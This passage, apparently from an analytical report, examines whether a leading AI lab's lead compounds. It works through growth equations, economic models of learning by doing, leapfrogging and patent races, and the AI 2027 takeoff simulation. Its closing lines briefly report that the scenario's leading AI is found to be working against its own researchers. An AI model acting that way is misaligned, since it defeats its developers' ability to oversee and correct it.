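This calculation gives the difference between the two blocs' growth rates, which is the amount automation adds to the gap each year. It belongs in the equation as a constant, $dx/dt = 0.53$, but Sytsma uses it as the coefficient $a$, which multiplies the gap. The two versions are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The constant and the coefficient both have units of "per year", so checking units doesn't distinguish them.

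Suppose the technology gap starts at 0.25, leaving deployment aside. If the leader gains a constant 0.5 a year, its technology is about 190 times better than its rival's after ten years. If the gap instead grows exponentially at 50% a year, the factor is about $10^{16}$. If the leader gains a constant 0.53 a year but the gap also decays at 15% a year, the factor levels off at about 34.

Research that keeps accelerating does produce a positive coefficient, but its size depends on how fast the pace is rising, not on how large a single speed-up was. With $r = 1.2$, $\lambda = 1$, software doubling every month and no leaks, the coefficient would be about 1.4 a year, well above Sytsma's maximum. It would not stay that high for 20 years, because software would approach its limits long before then. Sytsma's figure could therefore be too low for a short burst and far too high for the full 20 years.

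The model also keeps the rate of catch-up constant however wide the gap becomes. In a footnote, Sytsma says that catch-up which strengthened with the gap would turn unbounded divergence into "a very large, but finite, gap". The size of that gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens, which nobody has measured. Suppose a gap grows at 20% a year when it is small. If that rate falls by five percentage points for each unit of gap, the gap stops at 4, a factor of 55. If it falls by 20 points, the gap stops at a factor of 2.7, which is hardly decisive. The logistic form of catch-up has the opposite effect, because distance makes learning harder.

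### Intervening after the leader is five times richer

Sytsma then lets the follower respond once the leader's income reaches five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its purchases of hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's products out of other markets. He tests each response at three strengths on runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap. The percentages are the shares of those runs that then avoid such a gap by year 20.

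| Response | Strength | Positive technology feedback | No positive technology feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When denial fails to prevent the hundredfold gap in runs with positive feedback, even the strong version delays the gap by only 1.3 years on average, compared with 6.9 years in the runs without that feedback. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

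Sytsma attributes the contrast to most of these measures acting downstream of the research loop. That is true of the hardware and deployment measures, but full-stack denial also lowers $a$ directly. The strong version subtracts only 0.06 from a coefficient that can be as high as 0.50, so it rarely makes $a$ negative. In the same model, a government that could slow the leader's research feedback by more would do better. The result therefore doesn't show that late action must fail, though a rival government may realistically be able to do little about research inside another country's labs.

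The summary post claims that early, weak measures work better than late, strong ones. The simulations support this less clearly for divergence through hardware. In that case, strong denial works almost equally well at a range of early dates, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

Early action helps because it has longer to work before the gap becomes a hundredfold. If a measure cuts the gap's growth rate from 30% to 20% a year, it delays a hundredfold gap by 3.2 years when the follower starts at a twofold gap, and by 1.8 years at a fivefold one. Sytsma suggests that early action helps because the feedback is weaker at first, but after the head start fades, the equations give the same proportional growth at both gaps.

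### Putting labs into the equations

Knowledge moves between labs much faster than Sytsma assumes it moves between blocs. His fastest decay rate, 30% a year, comes from studies of how quickly industrial research loses its value, and it halves the technology gap in 2.3 years. Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month halves it in six and a half months. At Gan's rate, with Sytsma's middle values for $m$ and $n$, hardware reinvestment would widen the gap only if $b$ were about 4.5, but the highest value in Sytsma's range is 1.

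But labs probably reinvest faster too. Sytsma sets $m$ between 0.003 and 0.1 by considering a bloc that spends 0.3% to 10% of its income on AI infrastructure. This is another mismatch, because $m$ should measure growth in the hardware stock. If a bloc's existing hardware is worth 20% of its annual income and it spends 10% of that income on more, its stock grows by 50% that year.

The following version for labs avoids the problem. It is original, and it assumes that each lab spends the same share of its revenue on chips. The hardware gap then moves towards the revenue gap,

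$$\frac{dh}{dt} = q\,(y-h), \qquad y = x+e\,h,$$

where $q$ is the growth rate of the labs' chips plus the rate at which old ones wear out. The exponent $e$ says how much revenue rises with the number of chips. It is below 1 if a lab has to cut prices to sell more AI labour. When nothing changes, $h = x/(1-e)$, so the technology gap grows if

$$b > -a\,(1-e).$$

The reinvestment rate $q$ has dropped out, so faster reinvestment makes a gap grow or close sooner but doesn't affect which of the two happens. That depends on how much a lab learns from deployment, how quickly its technology leaks and how quickly its market saturates.

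In the next table, $e=1/2$, $r=1.2$, $\lambda=1$, leakage is 10.6% a month, and $a$ is $\varepsilon g_L-\delta$ in yearly terms.

| Leader's software doubles every | $a$ per year | Learning from deployment needed, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −1.04 | 0.52 |
| 2 months | −0.58 | 0.29 |
| 1 month | 0.11 | none |

The research and deployment loops reinforce each other, so a lead can compound even if neither loop would be enough alone. The first row still requires a large effect from deployment. If a lab's models did twice as much work for customers as its rival's, that extra use alone would have to improve the lab's technology by a further 43% a year relative to the rival's, before leaks. Nobody appears to have measured $b$ for AI labs, and Sytsma says his own range has no empirical precedent.

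This loop is also slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a fifth of the chips wear out each year, $q$ is about 1.4. Even with $b$ at 1, a gap in the first row would double only about every two years. A research loop strong enough to matter could finish in well under two years.

The equal-spending assumption may also fail. A trailing lab with wealthy investors, or one inside a company that profits from other products, can buy more chips than its AI revenue would cover. AI revenue then no longer limits how much hardware the lab can buy, which favours the follower whenever its backers are richer or more patient than the leader's.

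Investment widens a lead through feedback only if being ahead brings a lab more investment. If competition attracts investment to every lab, they all progress faster but, as in Burtsev's model, small advantages are no more likely to grow.

### Firms competing for the same users

Two blocs can each grow at home, but labs compete for many of the same customers. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, include this competition in a model of AI companies. A better model wins market share, the extra use produces feedback data, and those data improve the next model. Near the point where all firms are equal, a firm's capability advantage $x$ and data advantage $z$ follow

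$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -p\,x+b\,z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = c\,x-s\,z,$$

where $p$ is the rate at which competition erodes a capability advantage and $s$ is the rate at which data go stale. An advantage grows if $bc > ps$, the same condition as for Sytsma's flywheel.

Zhang and Zhang conclude that the market tips towards one firm once companies extract useful data fast enough relative to how quickly the data go stale. They say that their simulations confirm this threshold. But in a steady state, new data exactly replace stale data, and with that substitution the ratio cancels out of their formula, much as $q$ did above. What remains is

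$$\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\gamma(1-\alpha) > \delta_2.$$

The left side of the condition combines how strongly customers respond to quality ($\theta = 2.5$), the number of firms ($N = 4$) and the productivity of data ($\gamma = 1.3$ and $\alpha = 0.35$), and the right side is the erosion of an advantage ($\delta_2 = 0.6$). With these values the left side is 1.58, so the market should tip, but Zhang and Zhang describe their baseline as stable. More data might even weaken the loop, because in their production function each additional unit of data adds less when compute doesn't grow with it. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a data loop could work than for locating its threshold.

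In their model, a lab that stops improving could also quickly lose the revenue it reinvests. Customers compare AI models, so a rival's improvement lowers the value of one that hasn't changed. With the same inputs, if the frontier advances by 10% in a year, a firm that doesn't improve loses nearly 30% of its model's economic value. A leader that paused would lose revenue before the follower caught up in capability.

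Whether deployment widens the gap also depends on who gets the data. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which starts from robotics, compares firms that learn only from their own machines with firms that draw on a common pool. If every lab could use all the data equally well, the follower would learn as much from the leader's extra customers as the leader did, and $b$ in the equations above would be zero, however much both labs learned. The paper also stresses that it matters how long extra experience keeps improving the product. A leader that has already learned most of what it can from its customers gains little from having more of them.

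### Revenue in a single lab's feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues add revenue to their one-lab model. They give no rival, but a lab whose progress accelerates will pull away from an identical lab that started later, provided the two don't take revenue from each other. Their condition adds the loops together. If capability means effective compute, and data are left aside, it becomes

$$\ell_R + \eta\,(1+r_C) > 1.$$

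Here $\ell_R$ is the strength of the research loop, $\eta$ is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more effective compute, and $r_C$ is the part of the returns to research that comes from compute. In the brackets, the 1 accounts for revenue spent on training and $r_C$ for revenue spent on research.

Their calibration put the research loop at 0.56. With total returns of 1 and compute making up two thirds of research spending, $r_C$ is 0.67. Reinvestment would then push the lab past the threshold if $\eta$ were above 0.26, meaning that each doubling of effective compute raised revenue by at least 20%. The 0.26 figure is this report's own calculation. It suggests that a lab could accelerate through reinvestment even if its research loop were too weak to do so alone.

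Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect them to be slower. Their condition also assumes that a lab's compute purchases rise in proportion to its revenue, and that its growth doesn't raise chip prices. If several labs bid for a limited supply of chips, much of the extra revenue would go to chip makers through higher prices.

Revenue may not keep rising with compute either. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a leader's compute advantage can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. If customers eventually stop paying much more for better models, the leader has less reason to outspend its rivals, and the compute gap may shrink.

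## What do theories of learning by doing and leapfrogging predict?

Economists studied compounding leads between factories and between countries long before the question arose for AI labs. Some of their models explain how experience keeps a leader ahead, some explain why leaders get overtaken anyway, and some examine which competitor tries harder. These economists were writing about aircraft, cotton and patents, so the applications to AI labs below are this report's own, as are worked numbers without a named source.

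### Learning curves

Kenneth Arrow brought learning by doing into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow was struck by the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright's 1936 finding that the labour needed to build the $N$th airframe fell in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore cut the labour per airframe by 21%.

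A learning curve of this kind turns out to be a special case of the one-lab equation. Suppose hours per unit fall as $N^{-b}$, so that productivity is $P = N^b$, and a fixed workforce $L$ produces $LP$ units a month. Then

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = b\,L\,P^{\,1-1/b},$$

which is the earlier equation with $\lambda = 1$ and $r = b$. For airframes $r$ is one third, far below the threshold of 1. If one factory starts two years before an identical one, it is 73% more productive when the second has been working for a year, but less than 10% more productive when the second has been working for ten. To keep the gap from closing, $b$ would have to be at least 1, which means that every doubling of output at least halved the hours per unit.

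So experience alone doesn't lock in a lead, but it can if the more experienced producer also wins the customers. Suppose a firm that has made $N$ units needs $100N^{-1/3}$ hours per unit, and that one firm has made 1,000 units and its rival 900. The leader needs 10 hours per unit and the follower about 10.4, a cost advantage of under 4%. If every customer buys from the cheaper firm, the follower makes no more units and still needs 10.4 hours, while the leader needs only 5 by its 8,000th unit, less than half as many.

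Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences of Mrs. Thatcher*, applied this reasoning to trade. A country that already makes a product gets better at making it with experience, so existing patterns of trade tend to reinforce themselves. The argument assumes that the learning stays inside the country. If foreign producers learned as much from the leader's output as the leader did, the follower in the example would also need only about 5 hours.

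Arrow concluded that people learn from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones, and he measured experience by cumulative investment in new equipment. An AI lab's experience may therefore be better measured by counting its large training runs and the unfamiliar tasks its models have attempted than by counting the requests it has served. A lab probably learns very little from another request for a familiar task, such as tidying up an email.

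### When a product has nothing left to teach

Young (1991), in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade*, gave each product a limit beyond which further experience brings no improvement. Products in his model run from simple to sophisticated, and a country has finished learning about all those up to some level $T$. This level rises in proportion to the labour the country puts into products above it. Experience with one advanced product helps with the others, but countries do not learn from each other's experience.

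Without trade, a country puts half its labour into products it is still learning to make. With trade, the more advanced country moves labour into sophisticated products, which it is relatively better at making, and its exports push the less advanced country back towards products it has already mastered. In one case, where the leader is larger and only slightly ahead, the follower stops learning altogether. When two countries are the same size and one has a tiny advantage, the gap between them keeps growing.

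A follower can still overtake if it is much bigger. For small gaps, Young's equations give

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \tfrac12\big[(2+\omega)L_L - L_F\big],$$

where $X$ is the gap in $T$, $\omega$ is the leader's wage divided by the follower's, and $L_L$ and $L_F$ are their populations. A small leader can't supply the whole world with advanced products, so a large follower makes some too and learns from them. Young describes the necessary difference in size as several orders of magnitude. By this equation, however, a follower with slightly more than three times the leader's population would catch up from a tiny gap, because $\omega$ is then close to 1.

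If this model applies to AI labs, how much a lab learns may depend on what it sells as well as how much. If the leader wins the customers with week-long engineering projects and the follower answers cheap routine questions, the two could sell equal amounts of AI labour but learn very different amounts from it. RAND's deployment loop leaves out this difference because it counts only the quantity of AI at work. A chip shortage can protect the leader in RAND's model, but here, if the leader can't serve all its demanding customers, some of them go to the follower, which gains experience from their work.

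It is uncertain whether learning stops. Young found most empirical work on the subject "remarkably sloppy", since it did little to control for investment or separate research, but he thought there was enough evidence of plateaus to justify modelling them. He also cited a study of petroleum refining in which introducing new processes cut costs by 1.5% a year, while later improvements to those processes cut them by 4.5% a year. A lab that is first with a new method may therefore capture only a small part of the method's eventual gains.

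### How a follower overtakes

If learning by doing has a limit, a follower can overtake the leader when a new technology arrives. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) try to explain why economic leadership passed from the Dutch to the British and then to the Americans. In the figures they use, Dutch output per head was about 50% higher than the United Kingdom's in 1700 and 12% lower in 1820. The Dutch were well established in shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in spinning cotton, which the poorer English took up.

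The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces, and two kinds of goods, food and manufactures. Workers in both countries are equally good at growing food. Manufacturing improves with experience, which everyone in a country shares and nobody abroad can use. Britain starts well ahead in manufacturing and does all of it, while America grows the food. People everywhere spend a fixed share $\mu$ of their income on manufactures, so the British wage is $\mu/(1-\mu)$ times the American one.

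Take $\mu = 2/3$, so that British workers earn twice as much as American workers, and let a British worker make 10 units a day with the old technology. Then a new technology appears with which an inexperienced worker makes 6. A British manufacturer who adopts it pays the same wages for 40% less output and loses money. An American manufacturer pays half the wages and can compete with anything above 5 units a day. In general, America adopts the new technology and Britain doesn't if

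$$\frac{1-\mu}{\mu} < \frac{\text{output per worker with the new technology}}{\text{British output per worker with the old one}} < 1.$$

American workers then gain experience. The table assumes that the old technology has nothing left to teach, so British output stays at 10.

| American output per worker with the new technology | British wage divided by American wage | Share of American workers in manufacturing |
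|---|---|---|
| Before it appears | 2 | 0% |
| 6 | 1.67 | 11% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Just below 10 | 1 | 33% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 20 or more | 0.5 | 100% |

Once American output passes 10, the countries exchange roles, and Britain ends up growing all the food. British manufacturers still have no reason to switch to the new technology, because without experience they would make only 6 units a day with it. Their next chance comes with the next major invention, when Britain will have the lower wages.

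Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this to happen:

- The difference in wage costs between leader and challenger is large.
- The new technology at first looks unproductive to people experienced with the old one.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology eventually becomes much more productive than the old.

### Would a leading lab delay the switch?

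For AI labs, the new technology would be a new way of training models. The wage condition fits labs poorly because competing labs buy similar chips and recruit from the same pool of researchers, so a follower can't use low wages to sell an immature product profitably. But a lab that moves chips and staff to a new method gives up what they would have produced with the old one, and the follower gives up less than the leader does. The follower still needs investors who will pay for the transition.

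The next two conditions can be put into numbers. Let the leader be at software level 16 and the follower at level 4. The old method now doubles software only once a year. A new method would start the follower at level 6 and double its software every two months. The leader would start at

$$6\times\left(\frac{16}{4}\right)^{\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the carry-over, the share of the leader's advantage (in logarithms) that survives the change of method. If the follower switches at once and the leader never does, the follower takes the lead after 3.4 months. The table shows how long the leader can wait.

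| Carry-over $\varphi$ | Leader's level if it switches at once | Leader's level divided by follower's | Latest switch that keeps the leader ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | None |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 2.2 months |
| 0.75 | 17 | 2.8 | No reason to wait |

If half its advantage carries over, the leader drops from level 16 to level 12 when it switches to the new method. A month later, it has reached the level it would have had with the old method, and it is still twice as good as the follower. A lab that could foresee this would switch despite the temporary drop.

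British manufacturers in the model can't make that choice. Experience is shared across the whole country, so a single firm that switched early would take the losses of the bad years and share the benefit with everyone. Even a firm that expected every other firm to switch would do better to keep the old technology until the new one had become cheaper. A lab keeps much of what it learns, at least for a while, so it can treat early losses as an investment. It can also try the new method on a tenth of its chips. A rational delay is therefore much less likely for a lab than for an industry of many small firms.

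Leading firms may also hesitate because of a "replacement effect", which Brezis and colleagues take from research on competition between firms. A monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces one that already earns the monopolist profits. Brezis and colleagues report that the monopolist still innovates before its rivals in Gilbert and Newbery's model, which has no uncertainty, but may try less hard than they do in Reinganum's, where success is uncertain. A leading lab with large revenue from its current models resembles Reinganum's monopolist when nobody knows whether a new method will work. If the lab expects the method to work, it has strong reason to develop it before its rivals do. Leapfrogging between labs therefore seems more likely to come from a leader's misjudgement than from the mechanism that Brezis and colleagues describe.

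The hardest condition to judge is how much skill at automated research carries over to a new training method. In aircraft manufacturing, *Learning and Forgetting* found that some but not all of a firm's experience transfers from one generation of an aircraft to the next, which would put $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. An AI system that writes code, finds bugs and analyses results would probably be useful with any method, but detailed knowledge of how to keep one kind of training run stable might be worthless for another. As AI does more of the research, more of a lab's advantage comes from general research ability, so carry-over should rise and leapfrogging should become rarer. That is a guess, and a leader whose AI learned to do research on the old method might also keep proposing small improvements to it.

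*Learning and Forgetting* also found that a manufacturer's experience loses value over time, so unit costs depend more on recent production than the simple learning curve implies. A lab that stopped large training runs for a year might lose some of its lead even if no rival advanced, as staff left and skills went unused.

All of these results depend on where learning spreads. Brezis and colleagues assume that it doesn't spread between countries but spreads freely within them, because so much know-how passes through personal contact. Two labs in the same city would then share most of what they learn, and neither could build a lasting lead on experience. Labs in different countries would fit the model better. Brezis and colleagues point out that innovation is often even more local. In *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, Brezis and Krugman (1993) use the same mechanism to explain why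 upstart cities overtake established ones during major technological change.

### When a small lead makes the rival give up

The models discussed so far take research effort as given. In patent-race models, firms choose how much to spend on research after seeing who is ahead, and a tiny head start can decide the race immediately.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, start with two firms competing for a patent, which goes to the first to make a discovery. The longer a firm works on the discovery, the more likely it becomes to make it. One firm alone would make a profit on the research, but if both kept going to the end, each would expect a loss. Neither can speed up its work, so the firm that started first always has more experience.

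At some point in such a race, the leader has done so much that it would carry on even against a rival that never quit. The follower reaches that point later, so it must drop out when the leader gets there. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend money in the meantime and drops out at the start, even if it is only a day behind. This is called $\varepsilon$-preemption, after the symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in the two-lab model).

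The outcome resembles the dominance doctrine, in which whoever crosses the threshold first becomes impossible to catch. Here, however, the leader wins because the follower expects to lose and stops paying for research, not because the lead gives the leader's own research any special boost. Investors who believed the doctrine might likewise stop funding a trailing lab, which would make the doctrine partly self-fulfilling.

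A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. It gets that chance when research has separate stages, because a lucky breakthrough can put it into the last stage while the leader is stuck in the one before. It also gets a chance when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues study the delay in a race where each firm can take one step per period cheaply, take two at more than double the cost, or quit. They find the following pattern:

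| Follower's distance behind | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps |
| One step | Sometimes one, sometimes two | Sometimes two, sometimes quits |
| Two steps or more | One step | Quits |

As an example of the middle row, suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 0.8 and two steps cost 2. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The leader takes one step 40% of the time and otherwise takes two to be safe. The follower quits 76% of the time. It can draw level only if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, and a coin toss then decides the prize, so the follower wins about 5% of races from this position. If both had one step left, each would have an even chance.

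Two features of AI development give a trailing lab less reason to quit. A lab that comes second can still sell its models, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. Release delays may also keep a follower from knowing how far behind it is, and a leader from noticing that the follower is catching up. In this model, a larger prize also makes followers compete for longer and both firms try harder. People who think AI is worth more than any previous technology should therefore expect trailing labs to keep competing.

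In the bottom row, the leader also slows down. Once its rival has dropped out, it takes the cheap single step each period because it gains nothing by hurrying. A leader that pulls far enough ahead may therefore progress more slowly than it did in a close race.

### How much harder does the leader try?

In most models, if nobody quits, the leader tries harder than the follower and both try hardest when the race is close. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds this in a two-stage race, and *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds it in longer races where each firm's progress depends partly on luck.

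A small example shows why. Two labs each need two breakthroughs to win a prize worth 1. A lab that puts in effort $x$ has a chance $x$ per unit of time of making its next breakthrough, and pays $x^2/2$ per unit of time. Each lab chooses the effort that suits it best, given what the other does. Working backwards from the end gives these efforts:

| Breakthroughs still needed | Effort of the lab ahead | Effort of the lab behind |
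|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One and two | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| One each | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The leading lab wins the prize with its next breakthrough, whereas the follower's next breakthrough only brings it level, leaving a contest that demands a lot of effort. The follower therefore cuts its effort by 30%, and the leader puts in 50% more effort than the follower. If the follower catches up, both labs increase their effort sharply.

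This response strengthens the lead. The lab one breakthrough behind would win a quarter of the time if both labs kept working equally hard, but with the efforts in the table it wins only a fifth.

People in experiments behave roughly like this. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired subjects at random in simulated patent races and found that average effort was highest when subjects were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Those who started behind won less often. Subjects also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over. This suggests that leaks don't always discourage research, although they do in Gan's comparison of secretive and open labs. However, the stakes for these subjects were tiny compared with those at an AI company.

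Followers may also choose different research from leaders. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to prefer a riskier path that takes the same effort on average. Suppose a follower is three months behind and every safe project would leave it there. A project with a 20% chance of saving six months, but which otherwise loses more time, would raise the follower's chance of taking the lead from zero to 20%. The leader would gain little from the same gamble. A trailing lab therefore has a reason to try an unproven training method even without a cost advantage, which makes leapfrogging more likely than the mechanical models imply.

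### What happens to profits when the follower catches up

The leader doesn't always try harder than the follower. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, ask whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink. They find several effects, including a tendency for competition to move towards the position where the firms' combined profit is larger.

The following invented monthly profits show how this works.

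| Market | Each lab when level | Leader | Follower | Leader's loss if caught | Follower's gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models start a price war | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Customers want several suppliers | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In a price war, two equal labs earn 4 in total and two unequal labs earn 11, so the leader has far more to lose than the follower has to gain if the follower catches up. The leader therefore tries harder, and the gap tends to widen. When customers spread their spending between the labs, equal labs earn 10 in total and unequal labs earn 8, so the follower has the stronger incentive.

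Learning by doing can strengthen the leader's incentive to win sales. In Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan's 1994 model of competition along a learning curve, each sale lowers the seller's future costs and deprives its rival of that experience. The leader may therefore cut its price to win customers, giving up profit now to keep the follower inexperienced. AI labs could do this by selling access below cost, but whether it works depends on how much a lab learns from customers.

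In their 2001 and 2005 models of "step-by-step" innovation, Philippe Aghion and colleagues assume that a follower must catch up with the leader before overtaking it. When competition is fiercer, tied firms innovate more to escape the price war, while followers innovate less because catching up earns them little. In the table, a price war likewise raises the reward for breaking a tie from 2 to 8 and lowers the reward for catching up from 4 to 1.

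In their 2005 version, the leader doesn't try to advance. Whenever it takes another step, the follower automatically copies its previous technology, so the leader can never be more than one step ahead and gains nothing from taking another. A leading AI lab could be in a similar position if rivals always obtained its previous generation of AI through leaks just as the next one appeared. But profits in that model depend only on the distance between the firms. A real lab also earns more when better AI can do work that no earlier AI could, so it has a reason to continue whether or not it has a rival.

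### Effort in the two-lab model

The mechanical two-lab models hold effort fixed, so they can't represent a follower that gives up or a leader that relaxes. One extra parameter shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader's research effort (its spending on chips and staff) exceeds the follower's by a factor of $e^{\eta G}$, where $\eta$ is positive if the leader tries harder as the gap grows and negative if the follower does. For a small gap, the earlier equation becomes

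$$\frac{dG}{dt} \approx \big[(\varepsilon+\lambda\eta)\,g_L-\delta\big]\,G,$$

with $\varepsilon = \lambda(1-1/r)$ as before. Without leaks, the gap grows if

$$\eta > \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

At $r = 0.7$, a head start would fade if both labs put in equal effort, but it compounds if a leader with software twice as good as its rival's puts in at least 35% more. The leader in the two-breakthrough race above put in 51% more, which would be enough if one breakthrough were equivalent to doubling software quality. At $r = 1.2$, the gap would widen with equal effort, but a follower with software half as good could keep it from widening by putting in 12% more effort than the leader.

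Leakage doesn't remove this sensitivity. With $r = 1.2$, $\lambda = 1$, software that doubles every two months and leaks of 10.6% a month, a small gap closes if both labs put in equal effort. But a leader with twice the follower's software pulls further ahead if it puts in slightly over 10% more effort than the follower. Differences of this size are small compared with the uncertainty about $r$, and they could come from a single funding round.

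A lab that already spends all the money it can raise can't spend more when a rival gets close, so its $\eta$ depends on its investors. They may abandon a trailing lab, as the patent-race models suggest, or pay more to keep it in the race because they believe the prize is enormous.

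## What do simulations with a leading and a trailing developer show?

The best-known simulations of an AI takeoff model only one developer, so they estimate how fast the leader might progress but not what happens to the lab behind it. One of them supplied the timetable for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which an American company races a Chinese rival. The simulation covers only the American company, and the rival's progress was written into the story without being simulated.

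*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes the simulation and summarises two earlier models. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which uses economic equations, gave a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself after full automation, typically multiplying effective compute by 100 to 1,000. In GATE, an Epoch AI model, funding for software research comes from the whole world's output. As summarised in *Takeoff Forecast*, both models have a single frontier and no trailing developer.

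At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their simulation with the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses the model's latest version to project how restrictions would slow American labs. Its estimate of China's lag comes from the group itself, not from the model.

Simulations with two or more developers or economies are rarer. In the examples described earlier, Gan models a race between two countries, Sytsma models economic blocs, and Burtsev models three secretive labs.

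### The simulated leader

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This is an AI that does the work of the best engineer 30 times faster and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach it without AI help and with no more training compute. They then divide that time by the research speed-up AI would provide.

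| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time people would need to reach the next one | Median date in the simulation | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

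A simple formula comes close to the median results. As before, equations and worked numbers without a named source are original. If the speed-up rises exponentially from $m_A$ to $m_B$ as the work gets done, a stretch that would take people $H$ years takes

$$T = H\,\frac{1/m_A-1/m_B}{\ln(m_B/m_A)}.$$

This gives 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months for the three stretches, compared with their medians of about 3.6, 3.6 and 1.9. Their first median is shorter partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

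The speed-ups are largely informed guesses. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on small surveys of AI researchers. An itemised estimate gave a speed-up of 417 instead of 25, and they rejected it as too high. They are also very uncertain about how long the work would take humans alone, with an 80% interval for the last stretch of 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

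They put the returns to software research, $r$, at about 4, well above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. They derive this from two guesses about research by humans alone: ten years to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to reach a superhuman one. The second step raises cumulative research from 10 years to 15, which is 0.58 of a doubling. If that increase makes research about five times as productive, which is 2.3 doublings, $r$ is 2.3 divided by 0.58. If the second step took ten years instead of five, $r$ would be 2.3, and the next stretch would take people 60 years instead of 19. By the formula above, the leader would then need 11 months for that stretch instead of 3.6.

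### The trailing developer in the story

The leading company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Their amounts of compute come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute will reach 15–20% by the end of 2027, while China's stays at about 12% and moves into a single national effort. Dean considers these shares relatively well informed, unlike his estimates of how a lab would use its chips, which depend on the rapid progress in the story.

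DeepCent's lag, thefts and pace were invented for the scenario. In mid-2026 it is six months behind, and the Chinese government begins to pool the country's researchers and chips. Chinese spies expect only one chance to steal a model's weights, so they pass up the current model and wait for a better one. In February 2027 they copy Agent-2, a model that triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. A remaining spy leaks research secrets until August.

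By then DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's American competitors, which stole nothing, had released models in July that came close to the ones OpenBrain had in January. DeepCent's AI speeds up its research by a factor of 10, and OpenBrain's by a factor of 25. DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

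These numbers are not quite consistent. With a speed-up of 10 to OpenBrain's 25, DeepCent would work at 40% of OpenBrain's pace even if the two had equal chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate, from informal polls, that cutting a lab's compute to a tenth would reduce its speed to 40%. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, halving a lab's compute would reduce its speed to 76%. Together the two effects would put DeepCent at about 30% of OpenBrain's pace, with most of the difference due to its weaker AI.

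The lead times fit better. OpenBrain's speed-up was 10 in June, so DeepCent's AI in August is as useful as OpenBrain's was two months earlier. If DeepCent moved at 76% of the speed OpenBrain had at the same level, it would fall behind by another quarter of a month every month. It would be 2.7 months behind in November, compared with three months in the version of the story where the race continues.

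In the next table, the last column converts the lead into the time that people without AI would need to cover the same ground.

| Date in the story | Lead time | OpenBrain's speed-up over that stretch | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | About 1.5 | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | From 10 to 25 | 2.7 years |
| November 2027, race continues | 3 months | From 25 to 250 | 19 years |

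So the lead time halves between mid-2026 and November 2027, while the amount of research separating the two developers grows about 25-fold.

### Two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best AI is working against them, and in October a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each decision.

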